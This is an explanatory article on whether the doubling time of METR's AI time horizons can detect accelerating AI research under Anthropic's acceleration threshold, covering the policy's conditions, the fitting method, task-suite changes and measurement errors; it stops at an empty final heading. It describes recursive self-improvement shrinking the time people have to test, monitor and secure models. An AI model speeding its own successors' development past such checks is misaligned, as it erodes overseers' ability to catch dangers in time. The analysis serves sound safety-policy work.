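# Using the doubling time of AI task length to detect faster AI research

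## What an acceleration threshold needs from a measure of progress

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish safety policies that set out what they will do as their systems gain dangerous abilities. Most conditions in these policies concern what a system can do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. An acceleration threshold instead calls for action once AI progress runs at a stated multiple of an earlier rate. Applying it requires measuring how fast AI is improving, and no agreed unit exists for that. One candidate is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The time horizon of the best systems has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. If it begins to double faster, AI research may have sped up, though other things can also shorten the doubling time.

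### Why the speed of research became a trigger

AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments, including the experiments that go into the next model. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how this could lead to recursive self-improvement if a company hands a large share of the work to AI. Each model would do more of the work of building its successor, so each successor would arrive sooner, and people would have less time to check a model before it helps build the next one. Protection against theft, tests for dangerous abilities and monitoring all take calendar time, and a company that had planned two years for them might have only one.

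Anthropic gives much the same reason in its own policy: faster AI research could by itself very quickly bring on every other threat the policy covers, from biological weapons to sabotage by AI systems. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the pace of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". On 30 November 2026 the company introduced a delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses any new top model to improve future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days.

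A company could also ignore speed and wait until AI can replace its researchers, but research can accelerate substantially before then. In May, METR (2026), a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued that Anthropic's first risk report overlooked this possibility.

### Anthropic's two-part test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, contains both ideas. Two things can cross its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which two conditions must hold:

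(a) Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. The new rate must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.

(b) A substantial part of the doubling plausibly comes from automated research or engineering, rather than from more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so the trend seems likely to accelerate further if it continues.

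In a footnote, Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. Suppose that in a baseline year a company triples both its training compute (the computing power that goes into training a model) and the efficiency of its algorithms. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9, so doubling the rate means growing 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold. Anthropic adds that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, and its numbers illustrate why. If training compute still only triples, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three baseline years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, likewise estimates that algorithmic progress must speed up by about 2.5 to 3 times.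 She argues that the researchers' own labour must speed up by more than that, because finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as people.

The July version also covers the case where AI tools make research far faster than it would be without them, but overall progress holds steady or slows because other sources of progress are declining. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the two effects might continue to offset each other. In the same note, it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

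Events in the autumn of 2026 supported this concession. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that the acceleration fell short of a factor of two. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR's evaluators thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed this threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards "not yet". A day later, Cotra concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

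Once Anthropic finds that progress has crossed the acceleration threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, fund ambitious security projects, and publish its progress under outside review. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. A false alarm would therefore waste the company's time and money, while failing to detect the acceleration would leave it developing AI ever faster under safeguards it designed for slower progress.

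### The time horizon and its doubling time

The test does not specify how to measure "aggregate capabilities", and the time horizon is one way to do so. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time human experts need, at which METR predicts that an AI agent (a model with tools that works through many steps) will succeed with a given reliability, 50 per cent unless stated otherwise. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, has the agent try each task six times, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon refers to human working time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon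 of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The doubling time is how long the time horizon of the best models takes to double. Analysts plot each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has the same height, and fit a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. METR's first estimate was about seven months. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers by foxphilip, gives about 3.5 months for the period that began in 2024.

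Two conversions connect these figures with the language of policies:

growth per year = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

speed-up ratio = old doubling time / new doubling time

With a doubling time of seven months, or about 213 days, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/213), or 3.3, each year, the same figure that *METR Time Horizons* gives. With a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days, it grows eightfold each year. The speed-up ratio between the two is 7 / 4 = 1.75. Dividing the yearly factors gives 8 / 3.3, or about 2.4, which overstates the change, just as 18 would be the wrong answer in Anthropic's footnote. Doubling the seven-month rate halves the doubling time to 3.5 months and squares the yearly factor, from 3.3 to about 10.8.

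Halving the horizon's doubling time is therefore equivalent to part (a) only if a doubling of the horizon is a fair unit of AI progress in general.

### Four demands on the clock

A rule like Anthropic's needs a measure of progress that meets four requirements. One unit of the measure must represent the same amount of progress at every level. People must be able to read the measure soon enough to act on it. It must respond to the speed of research. It must also help show whether a speed-up comes from AI doing research work.

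On the time-horizon scale, the step from 8 to 16 minutes and the step from 8 to 16 hours each count as one doubling, but they may not take the same amount of research. If each doubling takes 10% less research than the one before, then at a constant research speed the doubling that starts at about 17 hours, seven doublings up from 8 minutes, would take less than half as long as the one that started at 8 minutes. A rule set to fire at twice the old pace would then fire even though research had not sped up. If doublings become harder instead, research could speed up while the doubling time stays the same. The scale is most doubtful at the top. foxphilip wonders whether horizons beyond a year mean anything, since people may be able to split even very complex problems into year-long pieces. METR excludes the crude version of this problem by counting only coherent tasks that nobody can trivially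 split, so a thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. Choosing tasks carefully does not, however, show how much research a further doubling takes.

Several delays add up before the doubling time can show that research has sped up. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, about as long as the 14 days for which Anthropic now keeps a new model out of its research. METR also skips some models, and it publishes horizons only for public ones, although companies use new models internally first. A trend needs several models, which arrive weeks or months apart. As Zinner points out, by the time the trend steepens, the research that produced those models is already over. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact, and a week later it added that this had already happened. The words "observe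 or expect" in part (a) let the company avoid this lag by acting on a forecast. Outsiders then have to trust the forecast. Anthropic's redactions, for example, kept METR from publishing the forecasts it had seen for future models.

It is harder to settle whether the horizon responds to research speed. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. Agents do worse on messier work. AI research includes many self-contained tasks but also many messier ones, such as deciding which experiment should get the computing power. A company that trained its models harder on checkable coding tasks might therefore lengthen their horizons without making discoveries any faster. The measure could also miss a real speedup in research. The doubling time reflects the net pace of progress, so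 if computing power grew more slowly while AI tools made researchers faster, the two changes could cancel and leave the doubling time the same. This is acceptable for Anthropic's current rule, since the company chose to count only a net acceleration, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how much AI is helping researchers.

The doubling time alone cannot show whether AI caused a speed-up. By foxphilip's figures, it fell in 2024 from about seven months to about 3.5, a twofold speed-up that would satisfy the arithmetic of part (a). He attributes the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step. That was a breakthrough in training method, and he does not credit AI with the research behind it. The shift also makes the baseline contentious. If 3.5 months is the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, the horizon must now double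 every 1.75 months to count as dramatic acceleration, which is growth of more than a hundredfold a year. With a seven-month baseline, the 2024 shift would already have met the threshold.

Attributing a speed-up to AI therefore requires data beyond the doubling time, on computing power, staff and how researchers work. Companies hold most of this data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a roughly twofold speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

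### Three uses of the horizon

How much each demand matters depends on how a policy uses the horizon. A level trigger fires when the best model's horizon passes a set number of hours. It requires a good argument that a model that can do tasks of that length can also do something dangerous, such as most of a research engineer's work. It doesn't require a baseline or an even scale. It resembles the first route in Anthropic's policy, the replacement of researchers. A level trigger is vulnerable to the task suite's ceiling and to errors in the human times. In the summer of 2026 METR still regarded any reading above 16 hours as unreliable, so nobody could have reliably checked a trigger set at 40 hours. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than a professional would in an ordinary job. If every human time were twice as long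 as it should be, every horizon would be too, and a level trigger would fire one doubling time early.

A rate trigger fires when the doubling time drops below some number of months. The same twofold error would not affect it, since the error moves every point on the logarithmic chart up by the same distance without changing the slope. That is a good reason to follow foxphilip's advice to watch the slope of the curve more than the current position on it. However, errors that grow with task length do change the slope, and METR has the least data on long tasks. A rate trigger corresponds directly to "dramatic acceleration" and depends on all four demands being met at once.

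The horizon can also serve as a cross-check. Evaluators compare its doubling time with other measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, and check whether they all sped up together and by how much. No particular horizon length or doubling time triggers action. Other policies measure progress in model generations or effective compute, as Anthropic's did in its March 2025 version, and the horizon could be compared with those measures in the same way. The horizon can be slow or uneven and still work as a cross-check, provided its errors differ from those of the other measures.

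## How the time horizon and its doubling time are measured

Two fits produce the doubling time. The first turns one model's successes and failures on a task suite into a time horizon. The second puts a straight line through the horizons of many models, plotted on a log scale against release date. METR has since enlarged the suite but still follows the procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A uniform error in the times humans take on the tasks doesn't change the slope of the line, so the errors that matter for a rate trigger differ between short and long tasks, or between old and new models.

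### The tasks and the people who time them

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine learning research problems. The researchers wrote the other 66 themselves and called them Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). These are single steps of programming work that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as judging from four file names which file is most likely to contain a password. Longer tasks include looking up a fact on Wikipedia (one minute), working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writing a script that does it (56 minutes), and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster (eight hours).

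The early part of the trend depends on the SWAA tasks, even though they look trivial. GPT-3 solved none of the HCAST or RE-Bench tasks, and GPT-2 could not work with the agent software, so Kwa and colleagues entered zeros for it on those tasks. Without SWAA, the chart would in effect begin with GPT-4 in 2023. Few tasks take between about 15 seconds and four minutes, and success rates jump across this gap between SWAA and the longer tasks, so a horizon in that range is hard to measure.

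For most HCAST tasks, the human times come from skilled contractors. They had about five years of experience on average, worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. For each task, Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values. If the successful times are one and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. The researchers preferred the geometric mean because people's times vary by multiples more than by fixed amounts, and because it predicted the models' success better. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, estimates in a January 2026 note for METR that ordinary averages would have been about 25% longer. The choice of average moves every horizon by a similar factor and has little effect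 on the slope.

Leaving out failed attempts has a less even effect. Only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes that person longer than six hours, so dropping the attempt makes the estimated human time too short. Kwa and colleagues dropped failed attempts because many contractors seemed to fail when they lacked the right expertise, got bored, or made a quick guess and moved on to a task where they expected to earn more. But failures were most common on the longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so the bias probably grows with task length. Kwa and colleagues concluded that they might be underestimating the pace of AI progress. When they applied the method to the contractors' results, the contractors had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying them for up to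 eight hours per task.

The timing method also changes with task length. METR's employees timed the SWAA tasks with a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt. Contractors timed the mid-length tasks, and on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes they spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours by definition, and an agent had to reach the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the task. Researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks.

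Such estimates became more common as the suite grew. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in TH1.1, METR's suite of January 2026, and report that 29% of them rely on an expert's estimate. The others typically had about four human attempts each. Kwa argues that even errors that grow with task length would barely change the long-run doubling time, since the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. However, he passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort how much the trend sped up in 2025. If the estimates for tasks above four hours were half of what they should be, a measured rise in the horizon from two hours to eight, or two doublings, would really be a rise from two hours to 16, or three doublings.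 This matters for an acceleration threshold because it compares recent models with earlier ones, and the recent models' horizons fall in the range where METR timed the fewest people.

*Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, raises a different objection, which is that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. If those people were faster than typical professionals by the same factor on every kind of task, all horizons would be too short by that factor, and the doubling time would not change. The small number of people is a bigger problem, because with four attempts per task, or none, nobody can check whether the bias is the same across tasks.

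### From success rates to a time horizon

An agent receives the same instructions and tools as the people did. The model works through a scaffold, software that runs its Python code and shell commands and returns the results, until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task (METR now makes six runs) and recorded each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, they set a pass mark that represented human performance.

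Using a pass mark rather than graded scores makes a large difference to some models' horizons. With graded scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a horizon of nearly two hours, about twice its published figure. Kwa and colleagues thought graded scoring was too generous, because earning half marks on most tasks is easier than matching a person half of the time. They also suspected that it made the trend too steep, because longer tasks more often have graded scores.

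The first fit then relates success to human time. In the form that Nguyen and Fithian use, with simpler letters, it is:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time of the task, and *a* and *b* are two numbers fitted to each model. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A 50% chance of success gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and an 80% chance gives odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.39. A larger *a* means more success at every task length, and a larger *b* means success falls faster as tasks get longer. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the *a* and *b* that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. Some tasks come in families of close variants, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, so Kwa and colleagues gave each task in a family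 of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero, so log₂(*t*) = *a*/*b*. Take an invented model with *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6, and measure *t* in minutes. Then log₂(*t*) = 4.2/0.6 = 7, and the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, a little over two hours. For the 80% horizon, set the log-odds to 1.39:

log₂(*t*) = (4.2 − 1.39) / 0.6 ≈ 4.69, so *t* ≈ 26 minutes

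The same two numbers give a predicted success rate at every other length:

| Human time of the task | Log-odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 32 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | −0.6 | 35% |
| 512 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |

The model's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. It still solves nearly a quarter of the tasks that take people more than eight hours, and it fails at about one in seven of those that take 16 minutes. Its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

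The ratio between the two horizons depends only on *b*. A model with *a* = 7 and *b* = 1 also has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes, but its 80% horizon is 49 minutes. Two numbers cannot describe the top and the bottom of the curve separately. Kwa points out that if a model gets better at hard tasks that it used to solve only a fifth of the time, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizons every 207, but the 80% trend is weaker confirmation of the 50% trend than it appears, because both horizons come from the same pair of fitted numbers for each model.

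The fitted curve can also differ from the success rates observed near the horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from 2025, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved close to 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, yet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. It solved none of the tasks of two to four hours, and those failures lowered the curve. A fitted curve is meant to use results from other task lengths, because any one band of lengths has too few tasks to be reliable alone. The critique gives the 60% figure a margin of 15 points either way. Still, a handful of tasks can noticeably change a leading model's horizon.

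In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the fit that discourages extreme parameter values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. It had less effect on older models, so the trend became slightly less steep.

Kwa and colleagues set each task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They could instead have estimated difficulty without human times by using item response theory, the statistics behind many school tests, which would rate a task as hard if most models failed it. Using human times lets them compute each model's horizon without reference to the others and report it in minutes and hours, which people understand. It also requires them to assume that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, an assumption Nguyen and Fithian drop in their own fits.

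### What a two-hour horizon means

The time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI only on average, so GPT-5 always solves a third of the tasks near its own horizon, never solves another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate mostly reflects which task the agent gets. Running a failed agent again would help only with the mixed third. Someone who knows which group each task belongs to can use the agent far more effectively than a 50% success rate suggests, but the horizon does not show which tasks are in which group.

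METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, rather than for an experienced colleague who already knows the code. Agents finish faster than these people largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go and need to look up fewer things.

A manager also cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are harmful or hard to spot. METR cannot measure horizons at such high success rates. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost all without faults. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors in their instructions or scoring, even a perfect model would succeed only 98% of the time, and its 99% horizon would be measured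 as zero.

Horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. Historically the error bars reached about a factor of two in each direction, and they have grown as the best models solve most of the tasks in the suite. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he does not know whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours, and he sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

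### From horizons to a doubling time

The second fit is an ordinary straight line:

log₂(horizon) = *c* + *d* · (release date)

The slope *d* is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/*d*. Kwa and colleagues fitted the line to models that were at the frontier when they were released, and dated each one by its developer's first announcement. OpenAI had already withdrawn the original GPT-3, so the researchers tested the closest available model and plotted it at GPT-3's release date.

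From 2019 to early 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or every 207 days in the paper's current version. Two models provide a rough check. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, in 74 months, which is one doubling every 6.3 months. The full fit gives a slightly longer doubling time, partly because o3 lies above the long-run line and has less influence on a fit to a dozen models than on a comparison of two. Kwa and colleagues took o3's position as a sign that progress might have sped up since 2024, but they had little confidence in a separate trend for that period, which included only seven frontier models. Estimates from larger task suites and later models have mostly given shorter doubling times.

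Recomputing the trend 10,000 times from random redraws of the task families, tasks and runs gave a doubling time between 166 and 240 days in 95% of cases. This range is much narrower than the range for any one model's horizon because the models' errors are shared. For example, a suite that happens to contain easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon. However, the interval reflects only chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs, not consistent errors in the human times. Even with six years of data, its upper end is about 1.45 times its lower end, and a rule that looks for a doubling of the pace within one year would have far fewer models to work with.

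Errors in the doubling time affect forecasts more than errors in the horizon itself. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With the 218-day doubling time they used in this example, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching one month would take only 0.6 years longer, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would take 4.8 years longer.

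The doubling time is a single number only if the horizon grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every equal period. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the first fit does not use release dates, so the horizons could have formed any pattern over time. Kwa and colleagues compared the exponential with a linear curve, on which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes every year, and a hyperbolic curve, on which growth speeds up so sharply that the horizon becomes infinite at a definite date. Both fitted poorly, while the exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation.

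They did not try curves with more parameters, because a flexible curve can fit the noise in a dozen data points and still predict badly. A double exponential, whose doubling time keeps shrinking, includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can always fit the data at least as well. An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, and the data did not show where it might level off. The choice looks less settled with the 2026 models, because four different curves fit the TH1.1 results about equally well, according to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

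Kwa and colleagues expect the exponential trend to fail eventually. An AI that could do at least half of the tasks human experts can do, however long those tasks take the experts, would have an infinite 50% horizon. The doubling time would have to shrink towards zero as models approached that point. This is a problem for an acceleration threshold, because faster AI research would also shorten the doubling time.

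### What clean tasks leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, and they involve no other agents to work with or compete against. Few penalize a single mistake or impose tight limits on resources, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Most real jobs differ in at least some of these ways. In follow-up work, METR also found that agents score substantially lower when their work is judged on its overall quality instead of by an automatic check.

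Kwa describes a further problem with automatic scoring. Developers can turn any task that a program can mark into a training exercise, and they train their models on huge numbers of these exercises. To avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which is hard. METR also mostly writes tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in one or two years. It tries to make them equally fair to people and AI, but the selection could still favour one side.

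Missing background knowledge can make a task take much longer. Kwa and colleagues took five real problems from one of METR's own code repositories and gave them to three models, to outside contractors and to the staff who maintained the code. In the four cases with times for both groups, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The easiest job for a maintainer, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and the models never completed it in about 30 runs. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times reasonably well but the maintainers' times badly. If those ratios held in general, a two-hour horizon would correspond to work that an experienced insider finishes in 7 to 24 minutes. Four cases are too few to establish that, but the direction of the effect is important for AI companies because their researchers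 are insiders.

To test whether AI progress is slower on messier tasks, as well as success rates being lower, Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 properties, such as whether a mistake could be irreversible, whether the agent had to check its own answer, and whether the situation was new. Each additional property lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. Progress was still about equally fast on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

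This is the paper's best evidence that the doubling time might apply to real work even though the horizons do not. But the average task scored only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

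## How the doubling time changes with the period and the version of the suite

Much of the difference between a doubling time of seven months and one of three comes from the year in which the trend line starts and the version of the task suite used to measure the horizons. The two effects can be separated because, when METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models on the larger suite and compared the two versions over the same periods. The doubling times below are METR's estimates for the 50% horizon, with confidence intervals in brackets where METR gave them. The yearly growth factors are 2^(365 / doubling time in days).

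| Models released | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

The 196.5-day figure comes from a hybrid trend that joins the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the TH1.1 horizons of later models. METR did not rerun the three older models on TH1.1, which would have needed large changes to the agent software. The TH1 figure of 195.8 days differs from the 207 days reported by Kwa and colleagues because it includes models released up to November 2025.

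The starting year affects the doubling time much more than the suite does. On TH1.1, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by a factor of 2.2, while switching from TH1 to TH1.1 over a fixed period shortens it by a factor of at most 1.3. The 196-day doubling time since 2019 includes the faster growth since 2024, so the horizon must have doubled more slowly than that before 2024. Doubling times of seven months and three months can both be correct quotes from the same METR post.

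The effect of the suite is still large enough to matter. METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on TH1.1, but 20% is the fall in the doubling time, from 165 days to 131. That fall means 26% more doublings per year (165 / 131 = 1.26). The difference arose because METR changed the suite and fitted the two trends to slightly different sets of models, not because companies had built better models. Measured against the pace since 2019, the speed-up since 2024 is 1.8 on TH1 and 2.2 on TH1.1, so the choice of suite could decide whether a twofold threshold had been crossed.

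### Why the larger suite gave a steeper trend

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The new tasks all came from HCAST. METR had left them out of the original paper, but they later passed its quality checks. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. METR also revised the human times of 26 tasks. Of the original 170 tasks, 102 carried over unchanged.

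The new suite lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones:

| Model | Released | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.1 |
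| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.1 |

The doubling time is shorter on TH1.1 than on TH1, mostly because early models have shorter horizons on TH1.1 and partly because recent models have longer ones. On TH1, the horizon grew from 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 5.7 doublings in about 32 months, or one every 5.6 months. On TH1.1, it grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 5.0 months. Of the extra 0.8 doublings, about 0.6 come from GPT-4's shorter horizon and only about 0.15 from Opus 4.5's longer one. METR's full fits show a larger drop in doubling time, from 165 days to 131, because they also use the models in between.

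The two versions of GPT-4 also show how much the measured growth in a single year can depend on the tasks. Between March and November 2023, the horizon grew by about two thirds of a doubling on TH1 but did not grow on TH1.1. The uncertainty for each model is about a factor of two either way, so neither result is secure, but the lack of growth on TH1.1 shifts more of the growth into 2024 and 2025 and makes the later trend steeper.

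The doubling time of the hybrid trend since 2019 barely changes, because slower growth before 2023 nearly cancels out the faster growth after it. Growth before 2023 is slower because GPT-2's horizon of two seconds comes from TH1 in both versions, while GPT-4's horizon is lower on TH1.1. A two-point estimate from GPT-2 to the first GPT-4 gives a doubling time of 6.7 months on TH1 and 7.3 months when GPT-4's horizon comes from TH1.1. With the lower GPT-4 horizon, the points also lie slightly further from a straight line.

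METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no fixed rules for choosing tasks, so adding tasks could change what the suite measures. Two tasks can each take a person an hour and still differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. If the added tasks at a given length include a larger share that GPT-4 fails and GPT-5 solves, the measured gap between the two models widens even though neither model has changed. METR considers TH1.1 the better suite and accepts that it estimates a slightly different quantity.

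GPT-4's fall must come mainly from changes among the shorter tasks. The fitted curve already predicts that a model with a horizon of about five minutes will fail almost every eight-hour task, so adding more such failures hardly moves the curve. The long tasks could have contributed to GPT-5's rise, and their human times are the least reliable in the suite. METR had timed people on six of the 14 tasks of at least eight hours in TH1, but on only five of the 31 in TH1.1. It uses estimates for the other 26.

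The doubling time on TH1.1 lies within the confidence interval from TH1, but this is a weak test of whether the two suites agree. METR warns that the interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, about two thirds of TH1.1, so a difference caused by chance should be considerably smaller than the interval allows. The comparison is more useful for showing how much a partial change of tasks can change the estimate, since it moved the doubling time since 2023 by 34 days.

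### The tasks mattered more than the software

At the same time as it changed the tasks, METR moved to different software for running the evaluations. Since 2023 it had used Vivaria, which it built itself. TH1.1 uses Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Had METR changed both together without further tests, nobody could have told which one moved the horizons. It therefore ran three models in all four combinations of old or new tasks and old or new software. Their horizons, in minutes, were:

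| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks alone raised o3's horizon by 23%, from 94 minutes to 116, and switching to Inspect as well raised it to 119. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed under any combination. Either change alone lowered GPT-4o's horizon by about a third, so the cause of its drop is less clear. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria than under Inspect. METR thinks its Vivaria set-up, including the prompts, suited those two models slightly better. On the new tasks, the choice of software made almost no difference for any of the three models.

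METR also tested two newer models on the old tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. METR found no statistically significant difference between the systems in either model's scores. A horizon can therefore change by a third through little more than chance in the runs and in how the curve fits them.

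The 35% drop in GPT-4's horizon is further evidence that the new tasks mattered more than the switch to Inspect. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model, so the switch cannot have caused the drop.

Changes in software will continue to affect the trend a little, because METR doesn't give every model the same scaffold. METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and fixes faults that would cause spurious failures. This is fairer than giving every model the same tools, which might suit only some of them. It also means that the measured progress includes improvements in scaffolds as well as models.

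### The correction of March 2026

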